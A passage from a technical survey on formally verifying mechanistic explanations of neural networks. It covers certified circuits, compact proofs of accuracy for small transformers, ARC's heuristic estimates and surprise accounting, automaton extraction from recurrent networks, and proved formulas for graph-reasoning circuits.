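For the *input guarantee*, both parts receive the same image, which can vary within a small region, and the components outside the circuit are set to zero. The verifier must show that the two outputs differ by no more than the tolerance throughout the region.

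The *patching guarantee* covers the choice of ablation values. The circuit runs on a fixed image, while the components outside it keep the activations they have when the full network runs on an image from the region around the fixed one. The verifier has to show that, for every such image, the circuit's output stays close to the network's normal output on the fixed image.

The search starts with the whole network and considers one component at a time, working back from the output. It removes a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit still meets the guarantee, so an inconclusive result leaves the component in. The comparison method follows the same steps but checks the match only on the original images. These are the averages for the input guarantee:

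| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Robust, sampled / certified | Seconds, sampled / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 34 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.31 / 612 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.11 / 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 |

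The 100 percent figure follows from the method, which never accepts a circuit without a proof. The small increase in circuit size is more interesting. On the digits, a certified circuit has about four neurons that the sampled one lacks and leaves out about one that the sampled one has. The sampled circuits are a weak comparison, however, since each had to match the network on only three images and nobody tested it on altered versions of them. A search that tried a few thousand altered images might have closed part of the gap in much less than ten minutes per circuit.

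For the patching guarantee, the comparison circuits came from searches that set the outside components to zero or to their averages:

| Network | Robust, zero / average / certified | Circuit size, zero / average / certified | Seconds for the certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 58.0% / 55.7% / 100% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 |
| Small photographs | 46.4% / 33.3% / 100% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 |
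| Traffic signs | 38.0% / 40.5% / 100% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 57.1% / 63.3% / 100% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 |

The certified digit circuits are smaller when removed neurons are given activations from nearby images than when they are set to zero or to their overall averages. Activations from nearby images probably disturb the network less, so the search can remove more neurons.

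These figures leave out cases in which the robustness check of a comparison circuit timed out. The check timed out in 1 percent of cases for the digits in the first table, but in 31 percent for the photographs in the second.

The proof for each circuit covers only small neighborhoods of the images chosen for it (three per circuit in the first table), not all images. On the digits, each pixel value may change by at most 0.01, and another person's handwritten 7 would normally differ by far more. Each group of images also has its own circuit, so the 100 digit circuits don't give one explanation of how the network classifies digits. When Hadad and colleagues increased the permitted change to 0.05, the certified circuits grew to about 29 of the 34 neurons, so they explained very little.

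The tolerance is also loose. In the first digit experiment, the circuit's score for the correct digit could differ from the network's by up to 2, and the proof didn't cover the other nine scores. A change of 2 multiplies the odds of that digit by about 7.4, so a certified circuit may still choose a different digit. In another test, the correct digit had to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. By that standard, 73 percent of the sampled circuits were already robust.

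Requiring both guarantees can also rule out unnecessary components. In the XOR example, removing either of two components broke a circuit, but removing both left one that worked. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the patching region includes the input region and any mixture of permitted activations is also permitted. Under these conditions, adding components to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. So if removing a group of components leaves a valid circuit, removing any one of them does too, and the search would already have removed it.

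### A small transformer

Somani applied a solver to a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. It had learned to choose the right closing quotation mark and the right closing bracket, with 128 possible inputs for each task. The quotation circuit had three connections and the bracket circuit six. For both, the solver proved four properties:

- *Equivalence:* the circuit makes the same projected decision as a short reference program on all 128 inputs.
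- *Invariance:* the decision stays the same when only irrelevant parts of the input change.
- *Necessity:* for every connection there is at least one input on which removing it changes the decision.
- *Robustness:* changing each of the last internal activations by up to 0.01 never changes the decision.

Somani points out that running all 128 inputs would have been enough to check equivalence. The solver is most useful for checking robustness, because it covers infinitely many combinations of changes to the activations. The robustness result applies only to those changes, though, and doesn't extend the match to any new text.

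The robustness check was inconclusive for a retrained copy with the same design because half of the inputs crossed between branches of the normalization formula. Reducing the permitted change to 0.001 didn't help, since the verifier's method can't follow a calculation from one branch into another.

Without the final normalization, robustness needs no search at all. The gap between two candidates' scores is then a weighted sum of the last activations. If each activation can change by up to ε, the gap can shrink by at most

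> ε × the sum of the absolute differences between the two candidates' weights.

If the gap is 0.6 and the absolute differences add up to 20, the decision is safe for any ε below 0.03. The version retrained without normalization passed and also had shorter formulas. In a five-connection quotation circuit, removing normalization reduced the encoding from about 113,000 logical statements per connection to 66,000, which is still a lot for such a small model.

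### Why attention is harder than ReLUs

Much of the remaining difficulty comes from attention. An ordinary layer multiplies variables by fixed weights, but an attention head also multiplies variables by each other. It multiplies the entries of a query by the entries of a key to compute how strongly one position attends to another, then multiplies the resulting attention weights by the values it copies. The queries, keys and values all depend on the input. Choosing a case for every ReLU therefore still leaves some nonlinear formulas. Complete methods exist for formulas with products of variables, but their running time can grow far faster with the number of variables than that of linear methods.

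Approximate bounds also work less well for attention scores than for ReLUs. Suppose a query entry and a key entry can each be anything from −1 to 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest linear bounds still allow any value from −1 to 1. A head in GPT-2 adds up 64 such products for each score, so bounding them separately can leave an error of up to 64 in either direction. Halving both ranges reduces the error to a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes it, whereas one split makes the bounds on a ReLU exact.

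The standard attention formula, softmax, adds exponentials and a division. Somani replaced it with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, but the products remain. Fixing the tokens turns the products into ordinary numbers, so a solver can check one prompt at a time, but the check then covers only a list of inputs. For a query that leaves the tokens open, Somani found the products manageable in the 8,000-parameter model but not at the size of GPT-2, where the verified circuit uses a fixed rule instead of learned attention scores.

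## Using the explanation to shorten the proof

A solver uses only the network's formulas, not what a researcher has learned about how the network gets its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses that knowledge to shorten the proof. If an explanation is right, large groups of inputs are alike in every way that affects the network's output, so a proof about a whole group should take far fewer calculations than running the network on each input. A *compact proof* is one that saves work in this way, and the amount of work saved is a rough measure of how much the researcher has understood.

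### A theorem and a calculation

The proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem about every network M of a given design, whatever its weights:

> C(M) ≤ the accuracy of M on all inputs.

Here C is a procedure that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second part of the proof is a record of running C on one network's weights. If C returns 0.95, the theorem implies that this network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs. The theorem is short compared with the calculation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

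The procedure C could compute the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, which takes the most computation, or always return 0, which satisfies the theorem with no computation but proves nothing about the network. The explanation helps in designing a C between these extremes. If the explanation is wrong, C returns a low number, but the result is still true because the theorem holds for all weights.

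### The largest of four numbers

The test network reads four tokens, each a whole number from 0 to 63, and should output the largest. It is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and on average the copies give the right output on 99.92 percent of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

According to the explanation, the head attends mostly to the largest token and copies it. Increasing a token's value by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, so a token gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much attention as a token one smaller. The token 50 gets about 92 percent of the attention in the sequence (20, 50, 31, 48) but only 53 percent in (49, 50, 49, 49), so the hard cases are those with several numbers just below the largest.

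Copying works because attending to a token raises that token's own score more than any other's. This fails for roughly the seven smallest tokens, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences contain no token larger than 6. The order of the tokens has little effect on the answer. The last token also makes a small contribution to the scores without passing through the head.

### Covering 16.8 million sequences

The most accurate compact proof checks only *pure sequences*, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other. To see why that is enough, ignore the order of the tokens and compare the right answer with one wrong answer. A token with attention score s gets the share eˢ/Z of the attention, where Z is the sum of eˢ over all four tokens. Let c be the lead that the right answer would get if the head attended only to that token, and let d be the lead from the last token's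 direct contribution. Then

> lead = d + (sum of eˢ · c) / Z.

Z is positive, so multiplying by it doesn't change who is ahead:

> Z · lead = sum of eˢ · (c + d).

Each token now adds a separate term, so the total for the sequence (50, 31, 12, 40) is exactly halfway between the totals for (50, 31, 31, 40) and (50, 12, 12, 40). If the network is right on both of those sequences, their totals are positive, so the total for (50, 31, 12, 40) is also positive and the network is right on it too.

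C checks about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third token, each with a few possible numbers of copies. For each one, it assumes the least favorable order of the tokens. It multiplies the network's weight matrices together once and reuses the results. The whole check takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), compared with 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) for running every sequence. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, rather than with the fifth power as it does when running every four-token sequence.

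The cubic proof gives an average bound of 95.31 percent. This bound is below the true accuracy because C does not count a sequence as correct if one of its pure sequences fails in the worst order, even if the network answers the sequence itself correctly.

### Worst-case ablation

Proofs that use less computation can't check every combination of three tokens. They use *worst-case ablation*, which replaces an unexplained part of the network with whichever of its possible values is worst for the right answer. If the right answer still scores highest, it will do so for every possible value of that part.

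For example, C finds the most harmful direct contribution that any last token can make and uses it for all sequences, instead of combining every possible last token with every possible largest token. It also groups all third tokens well below the largest. The head gives these tokens little attention, so assuming the worst about what it copies from them loosens the bound only slightly.

As in bound propagation, worst values chosen separately may never occur together. For example, two parts might contribute 10 and −9 when the last token is odd, and −10 and 11 when it is even. Their sum is always 1, but their separate worst values add to −19. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other, so that the two cancel before C takes any worst values. Without this step, the bound for the basic sub-cubic proof drops by half.

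| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores reduced to their main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with the direct contribution reduced to its main pattern | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with both reduced | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Sub-cubic, without moving the predictable portion | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

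When C reduces a part to its main pattern, it must also bound the remainder, and the accuracy it proves depends heavily on that bound. A cruder bound on the remainder of the direct contribution lowers the proved accuracy from 63.3 percent to 0.0003 percent, or about 57 sequences.

The last five proofs take about the same amount of computation here, because their savings appear only in larger networks. Even the cubic proof isn't really needed for this network, since running it on every sequence takes under three minutes at 100,000 runs per second. The experiment is useful because the exact accuracy is known, so we can measure how much each shortcut loses.

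### What an accuracy bound proves

All these figures are lower bounds on accuracy, not proofs that the network equals its explanation. A bound of 95.31 percent does not rule out errors on about 787,000 sequences, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

If the explanation is "return the largest number", accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's top answer agrees with it. The bound on accuracy then limits how often they disagree. A sampling bound does the same, but with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. Only a bound of 100 percent would prove that the network's top answer matches the explanation on every input.

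The bound is evidence that the network works by attending to the largest token and copying it, but it doesn't prove this. A badly wrong explanation would probably have led to a useless bound. Gross and colleagues found that proofs based on a single main pattern of attention gave better bounds for networks that fit the pattern more closely. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds.

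### How small errors compound

The part of a network that the explanation can't cover is the hardest to deal with. Even if each leftover error is tiny, the errors can make the bound too loose to be useful after a few layers.

Suppose an explanation describes 100 activations with an error of at most 0.01 each, and every value in the next layer is a sum of all 100 with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If the errors all push a sum in the same direction, its error is

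> 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1,

which is ten times the original. A second layer of this kind raises the limit to 1 and a third to 10. If the errors have random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical error after one layer is

> √100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The typical error stays at about 0.01 in the later layers too. After three layers, the worst-case limit is a thousand times the typical error, which is much larger than most differences between scores.

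Multiplying the layers' weights together would show how much cancels, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that calculation. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they separately simplified each matrix that helps produce the attention scores. The combined error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the noise stays small.

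### Rearrangements and modular addition

*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and return the rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs.

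In their explanation, the score of a candidate answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. The proof uses this as follows:

1. Build an idealized network from the trained weights, in which the neurons follow the explanation exactly.
2. Run it on a single pair. The right answer has the same lead on every other pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each pair, calculate a limit on how far the differences between the real and idealized networks could reduce that lead.
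4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealized network, and the differences between the idealized and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network is also right on that pair. The check took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every pair took 2.20 seconds.

Of the 100 networks, 45 got a bound of at least 95 percent. About half got a bound of zero, although the networks were right on essentially every pair. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires. For the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7 percent.

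An earlier explanation, which describes groups of inputs that each neuron treats alike, gave a bound of zero for every network, but that doesn't show it is false. Wu and colleagues think it correctly describes individual neurons but not how they combine, and they admit that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A bad bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a good one is strong evidence for it. Interventions on activations had the opposite weakness here, because the ones earlier researchers had used to support the older explanation gave similar results on a network where it could not be right.

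For modular addition, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained a step that earlier researchers had described only by running it on every input. Their networks add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. For a candidate answer c and a frequency k, the explanation starts from the identity

> ∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

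where φ runs from −π to π. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the area under the curve makes a good score for c. The network has 512 neurons in this step, and each adds roughly one rectangle to an approximation of such an area. The neuron's angle φ determines the rectangle's height, and its weights determine the width.

Yip and colleagues bound the error using the fact that the slope of the relevant curve is never steeper than 2. At a distance x from the neuron's angle, the curve and the top of the rectangle differ by at most 2x. A rectangle that extends r to each side therefore has an error of at most 2r². This bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers every input.

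In the main network, the error limits were 48 to 70 percent of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were 3 to 5 percent. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know no quick way to calculate by how much, which is the compounding problem again. They also trained 150 more networks, and in 100 of the 151, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, as the explanation requires. The error limits apply to one step and don't bound how often the network adds correctly.

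### Larger models and machine-written proofs

Researchers wrote each of these proofs by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers with a single list of features. The proof then follows the error of that description through the model:

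> error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error in this layer.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, which was 10 in the example of compounding noise. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting limits were useful for a single layer of neurons but too large to prove anything about the whole model.

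Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent, but made the crosscoder's descriptions of the activations about 20 percent less accurate. That is a reasonable trade-off, but the training hasn't yet produced a useful bound for the whole model.

AI systems can also write the general theorems. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced theorems about attention from one prompt, without further human help, and the proof checker Lean verified them. The theorems concern what attention can compute in general, so a proof about a trained model would still need a calculation on its weights.

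When a network has no noise to bound, a proof can cover a very large domain. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied networks whose weights a language model had written from a description of the task, without training. They certified 12 of 15 as exact on every input in a stated domain. One network checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid. Its proof covers all 10¹⁶ possible numbers but had to follow only 145 internal states, and it took 0.1 seconds. Researchers who study trained networks have to discover the mechanism first, and they also have to bound leftover errors that these written weights don't have.

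### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-4 work, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have no effect in practice. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that proving a pattern is absent is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it because the digits show no sign of a pattern.

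ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, which allow that kind of reasoning. An estimate assumes that parts of the network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and changes when someone does. In the example of compounding noise, the estimated error after three layers would be about 0.01 instead of 10. ARC's heuristic explanation of the Max-of-4 network roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are.

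To judge such explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*, which measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to chance:

> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts the details that the explanation has to take as given. The second is large if the observed behavior would still be unlikely even given those details. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight yes-or-no inputs returns "true" on all 256 input combinations.

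| Explanation | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

In the second row, each of the 256 results has a probability of 0.75, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits. With the last pattern, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of the two must be true and the final OR always returns "true". This explanation is therefore also a proof. The method accepts a lookup table as an explanation only if no other explanation has a lower total.

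### ARC's newest results

Since 2025, ARC has aimed for estimates that are at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. *Competing with sampling* requires these estimates to be *mechanistic*, meaning that they are derived from the network's structure without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose the known structure of a program with n-bit inputs suggests that it returns 0 on average, but 100 tested inputs all return 1. Sampling gives an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because the 100 results don't change the estimate of 0 for the untested inputs.

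*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the main published result, a method for estimating a network's average output without running the network on any inputs. The paper studies networks with random weights, made of ordinary layers without attention. The method starts with the average and spread of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how these change in each layer. Versions that use more computation also track how groups of three or four activations vary together.

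For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within about 30 percent, while a sample of that size would usually not contain the event.

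These networks were untrained, however. Trained weights contain structure that the default assumptions miss, so the estimator also needs an explanation of that structure as input. ARC reported partial progress in 2025 on networks with one trained layer. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

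### What an estimate gives up

An estimate can be wrong without any sign of error. The same ARC researcher acknowledges that an estimator may perform terribly if its default assumptions are false. ARC conjectures that some further structure must then explain the failure, and that adding it would correct the estimate. Even if this is true, it doesn't help someone who has to rely on the estimate before anyone has found that structure.

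For a claim about every input, an estimate is considerably weaker than a proof. Max-of-4 has 16,777,216 possible sequences, so a proof that the explanation and the network disagree on fewer than one in 16,777,216 would certify that they never disagree. An estimate that low would not certify this, since it could easily be off by more than one sequence.

ARC also gives up checking the explanation. In the compact proofs, a false explanation can only weaken the bound, whereas ARC's estimator may use the explanation it receives without checking it. That explanation could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to read. The guarantee would have to come from the process that produces explanations, which ARC plans to run alongside training. One reason is that many cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.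 If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of the finished network would reveal the mechanism, but a record of its training still might.

ARC considers the exchange necessary because it wants to estimate the chance of catastrophic behavior in large models. Such behavior may be too rare for sampling to find, and the worst-case limits may be too loose to rule it out. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* objects that a search for explanations will tend to concentrate on what makes the model perform well, so a harmful behavior that never affects its performance in training could go unexplained. Someone who has since returned to ARC replied there that the group has much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than it had in 2025.

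## Proofs for inputs of unlimited size

Compact proofs covered networks that read a fixed number of tokens. Other networks read strings, family trees or graphs of any size, so no program can run them on every input. Testing every input up to some size isn't enough, however high the limit, because an internal counter might reach its maximum only on a longer string. A proof has to show that if the network and its explanation disagree on any large input, they also disagree on one of a finite set of small inputs, which a program can check.

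### Finite automata

This argument is easiest for a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table, based on its current state and that symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting.

Suppose one automaton has three states, another has two, and both read strings of 0s and 1s. Running them side by side gives a pair of states at the start and after each symbol, and only 3 × 2 = 6 pairs are possible. If the same pair occurs twice, cutting out the symbols in between leaves a shorter string that ends in the same pair. The shortest string on which the automata disagree therefore never repeats a pair, so it has at most five symbols. There are 63 strings of up to five symbols, including the empty one. If the automata agree on all of these, they agree on every string.

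A *recurrent network* also reads one symbol at a time, but its state is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them. Researchers have extracted automata from such networks since the 1990s, hoping that a small automaton would describe what the network had learned.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, finds an automaton for an unknown set of strings using two kinds of query. A *membership query* checks whether a string is in the set. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the strings in the set, and returns a counterexample if it doesn't.

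The algorithm keeps a table with beginnings of strings as rows and endings as columns. Each entry records whether the beginning followed by the ending is in the set. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states. Once the table determines where every state goes after every symbol, the algorithm proposes that automaton. Suppose the set contains all strings of a's whose length is divisible by three:

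1. The empty string is in the set and "a" is not, so they need different states. "aa" isn't in the set either, so for now it shares a state with "a".
2. The algorithm proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only the empty string.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa".
4. The algorithm adds the ending "a" to the table. Adding it to "a" gives "aa", which isn't in the set, but adding it to "aa" gives "aaa", which is. So "a" and "aa" need different states.
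5. The algorithm proposes three states arranged in a circle, and the equivalence query confirms them.

If the equivalence queries are exact, the final automaton is correct on every string. A membership query takes only one run of the trained network, but an exact equivalence query is much harder because it amounts to checking that the automaton and the network agree on every string.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, replaced it with an approximation. Their program divides the network's possible states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second automaton. It starts with a single region and explores both automata in parallel:

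- If the proposed automaton and the network classify a string differently, the string is a counterexample.
- If two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton, the program finds an ending that should distinguish them, adds it to both and runs the network. Either the automaton is wrong about one of the longer strings, which is then a counterexample, or the region contains network states that behave differently and the program splits it.
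- If the exploration finishes without a conflict, the program accepts the proposed automaton.

Every counterexample is real, because the program has confirmed it on the network. But when the program accepts an automaton, this doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network on untested strings, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. The program follows only one network state from a region to determine where that region leads, and other states in the same region may lead elsewhere. In one experiment, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

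The method is very good at finding errors, though. One network trained to recognize simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but within seconds the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network correctly classified about 44,600 training strings by whether their parentheses were balanced, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

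### What no program can decide

Exact equivalence queries are *undecidable* in general if the network computes with unlimited precision, which means that no program can always stop with the right answer. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves this for recurrent language models with one layer of ReLUs and rational weights, compared with automata that assign a probability to every string.

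One activation can store a text of any length in the digits of a fraction, which allows a recurrent network to simulate any computer program. In their proof, Marzouk and de la Higuera build the network so that one neuron stays at 0 until the simulated program halts. While that neuron is 0, the network gives a string of n a's the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as does a certain one-state automaton. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent only if the program never halts. No general method can determine whether a program halts, so none can determine whether the two are equivalent.

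Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, covers an even simpler undecidable problem, whether a recurrent network accepts any string at all. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks only four neurons wide can simulate any program if they repeatedly process their own output. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove the broadest result in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that every property of the function a recurrent network computes is undecidable unless all networks have it or none do. However, their model of a network includes ordinary instructions for counting and jumping, so the result is less informative about networks made only of weights and activations. They note that it doesn't rule out checks for restricted kinds of network.

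Real networks have finite precision. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), recurrent networks with step-shaped activations, finite precision and a fixed amount of computation per symbol can recognize only the languages that finite automata can. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a similar result for ReLU networks. The argument about pairs of states then applies, so the comparison is decidable. But a network with 50 activations of 32 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states, or more than 10⁴⁸¹, far too many to explore one by one.

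Allowing a tolerance can also make the problem decidable. Suppose the network and the automaton each assign probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings, and the goal is to find out whether they ever differ by more than 0.01 on a string. A program can compare the two probabilities of each string, in order of length, until the strings checked have a total probability of at least 0.99 under both. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most 0.01 under either, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.01.

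This certificate is valid for strings of every length, but it barely constrains how the models differ on long ones. Most long strings have such small probabilities under both models that the certificate would hold even if one model gave them a million times the probability the other did. It also requires knowing that the network's probabilities add up to 1, which is undecidable for ReLU models with unlimited precision.

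### Reading a formula off a circuit

A restricted design can make a complete proof practical. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe trained networks to answer questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a father or whether a path of at most six edges connects two points. Each network applies the same small circuit to every person or pair, so its number of weights doesn't grow with the size of the tree or graph. Between steps, the network reduces its internal state to values of +1 and −1.

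To extract a formula, the checker divides the inputs into cases and calculates an interval for every value in the circuit, as in bound propagation. It rounds the ends of each interval outward so the true value always stays inside.

A person can have any number of relatives, but the checker needs to consider only finitely many cases. Where the network takes the largest signal from a person's relatives, the result depends only on whether at least one of them sends a signal. Where it adds the signals up, it caps the total at 8. Each signal contributes about 0.482, so 17 or more always reach the cap. The checker can therefore treat each count from 0 to 16 separately and all counts of 17 or more as one case.

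One circuit determines whether a person has a father. It receives a signal of 0 if there is no father and about 0.482 if there is one. From this it calculates four values, replaces each with +1 or −1 according to its sign, and combines the signs s₁ to s₄ into a score:

> score = 2.3206·s₁ + 2.3226·s₂ − 4.7865·s₃ − 7.1275·s₄ − 1.1646

A score of zero or more means yes. These are the intervals:

| Value | No father | Sign | Has a father | Sign |
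|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.6355 to 7.6356 | + | 7.7314 to 7.7315 | + |
| Second | 3.5970 to 3.5971 | + | 5.9181 to 5.9182 | + |
| Third | 0.0047 to 0.0048 | + | −8.0058 to −8.0057 | − |
| Fourth | 0.1522 to 0.1523 | + | −7.1232 to −7.1231 | − |
| Score | −8.4355 to −8.4354 | no | 15.3924 to 15.3925 | yes |

No interval contains zero, so both answers are certain. The extracted formula is "there is a y who is the father of x", and it matches the circuit on every finite family tree that obeys the stated rules, such as nobody having two fathers.

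The third value is barely positive for a person without a father. If it were slightly below zero, s₃ would become −1 and the score would rise by 2 × 4.7865 to about 1.14, so the circuit would wrongly answer yes for everyone without a father. A test that records only answers wouldn't reveal how narrow this margin is. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so applying it to a computer would also require showing that rounding errors stay within the margin.

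### Shrinking a counterexample

The extracted formula is already a proved explanation of the circuit. Hara and Watanabe also wanted to know whether the circuit had learned the intended rule, so their checker compares the formula with the rule. It has to prove that the rule is true on every input where the formula is true, and vice versa. Each of these claims is called a *containment*.

Suppose the formula is "y is a parent of a parent of x", and in some enormous family tree it is true for a pair x and y but the rule is false. If we remove everything except x, y, the person between them and the two parent links, the formula is still true. The rule is still false, because it requires only that certain links exist, and removing people and links can't create new ones. So if the formula is ever true where the rule is false, this also happens in a tree with at most three people, and the checker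 can try all of those. Formulas with more variables require checking larger trees, but still only finitely many.

The checker used this method to prove that a circuit for paths of up to six edges was correct, although the circuit's formula differed from the intended rule. For the longer paths, the rule combines a path of up to four edges with one of up to two, in that order. The circuit had learned the opposite order.

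The shrinking argument can fail if a formula requires a link to be absent, because removing links could make the formula true. The checker doesn't support such formulas and returns an inconclusive result.

In a smaller experiment, the answer for two points in a graph depended on only four yes-or-no facts: whether an edge runs in each direction, and whether each point is red. All 16 combinations occur in graphs with two points, so checking those 16 covers graphs of any size. A weaker checker compared circuits with the rule on eight fixed graphs of four points. In one set of runs, it accepted all ten circuits, although two were wrong. The eight graphs must have lacked at least one combination that those two circuits got wrong.

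### Perfect test scores without a proof

The main experiment had ten tasks, plus four auxiliary tasks that supplied parts for later circuits. Each task had ten training attempts. The checker verified 74 of the 100 main attempts and 22 of the 40 auxiliary ones. Of the other 44, it found counterexamples for 18 and was inconclusive on 26. In all 26, it had extracted a formula that provably matches the circuit, and failed only at comparing the formula with the intended rule.

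| Task | Verified | Counterexample | Inconclusive | No errors in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a father | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Uncle | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Path of up to six edges | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Exactly two outgoing edges | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sister | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

For the Sister relation, six of the ten selected circuits made no errors in about 2.85 million validation and test predictions each, but the checker could verify only one of them. Its results for the other five were inconclusive, so those circuits may be right or wrong.

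Some inconclusive circuits with perfect test scores were wrong. Two circuits that were supposed to recognize points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing edges also required the graph to contain at least one point that wasn't red. Each point in the test data had a 25 percent chance of being red, so even a ten-point graph would be entirely red only about once in a million. Hara and Watanabe found the mistake by reading the extracted formulas, then confirmed it by running the circuits on all-red graphs. Another inconclusive circuit was right, but its formula contained a redundant condition that the checker hadn't simplified.

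A proved formula may also be hard to read. For "next to a red point", the ten extracted formulas ranged from 34 to 355,428 characters, although all simplified to the same 34-character formula.

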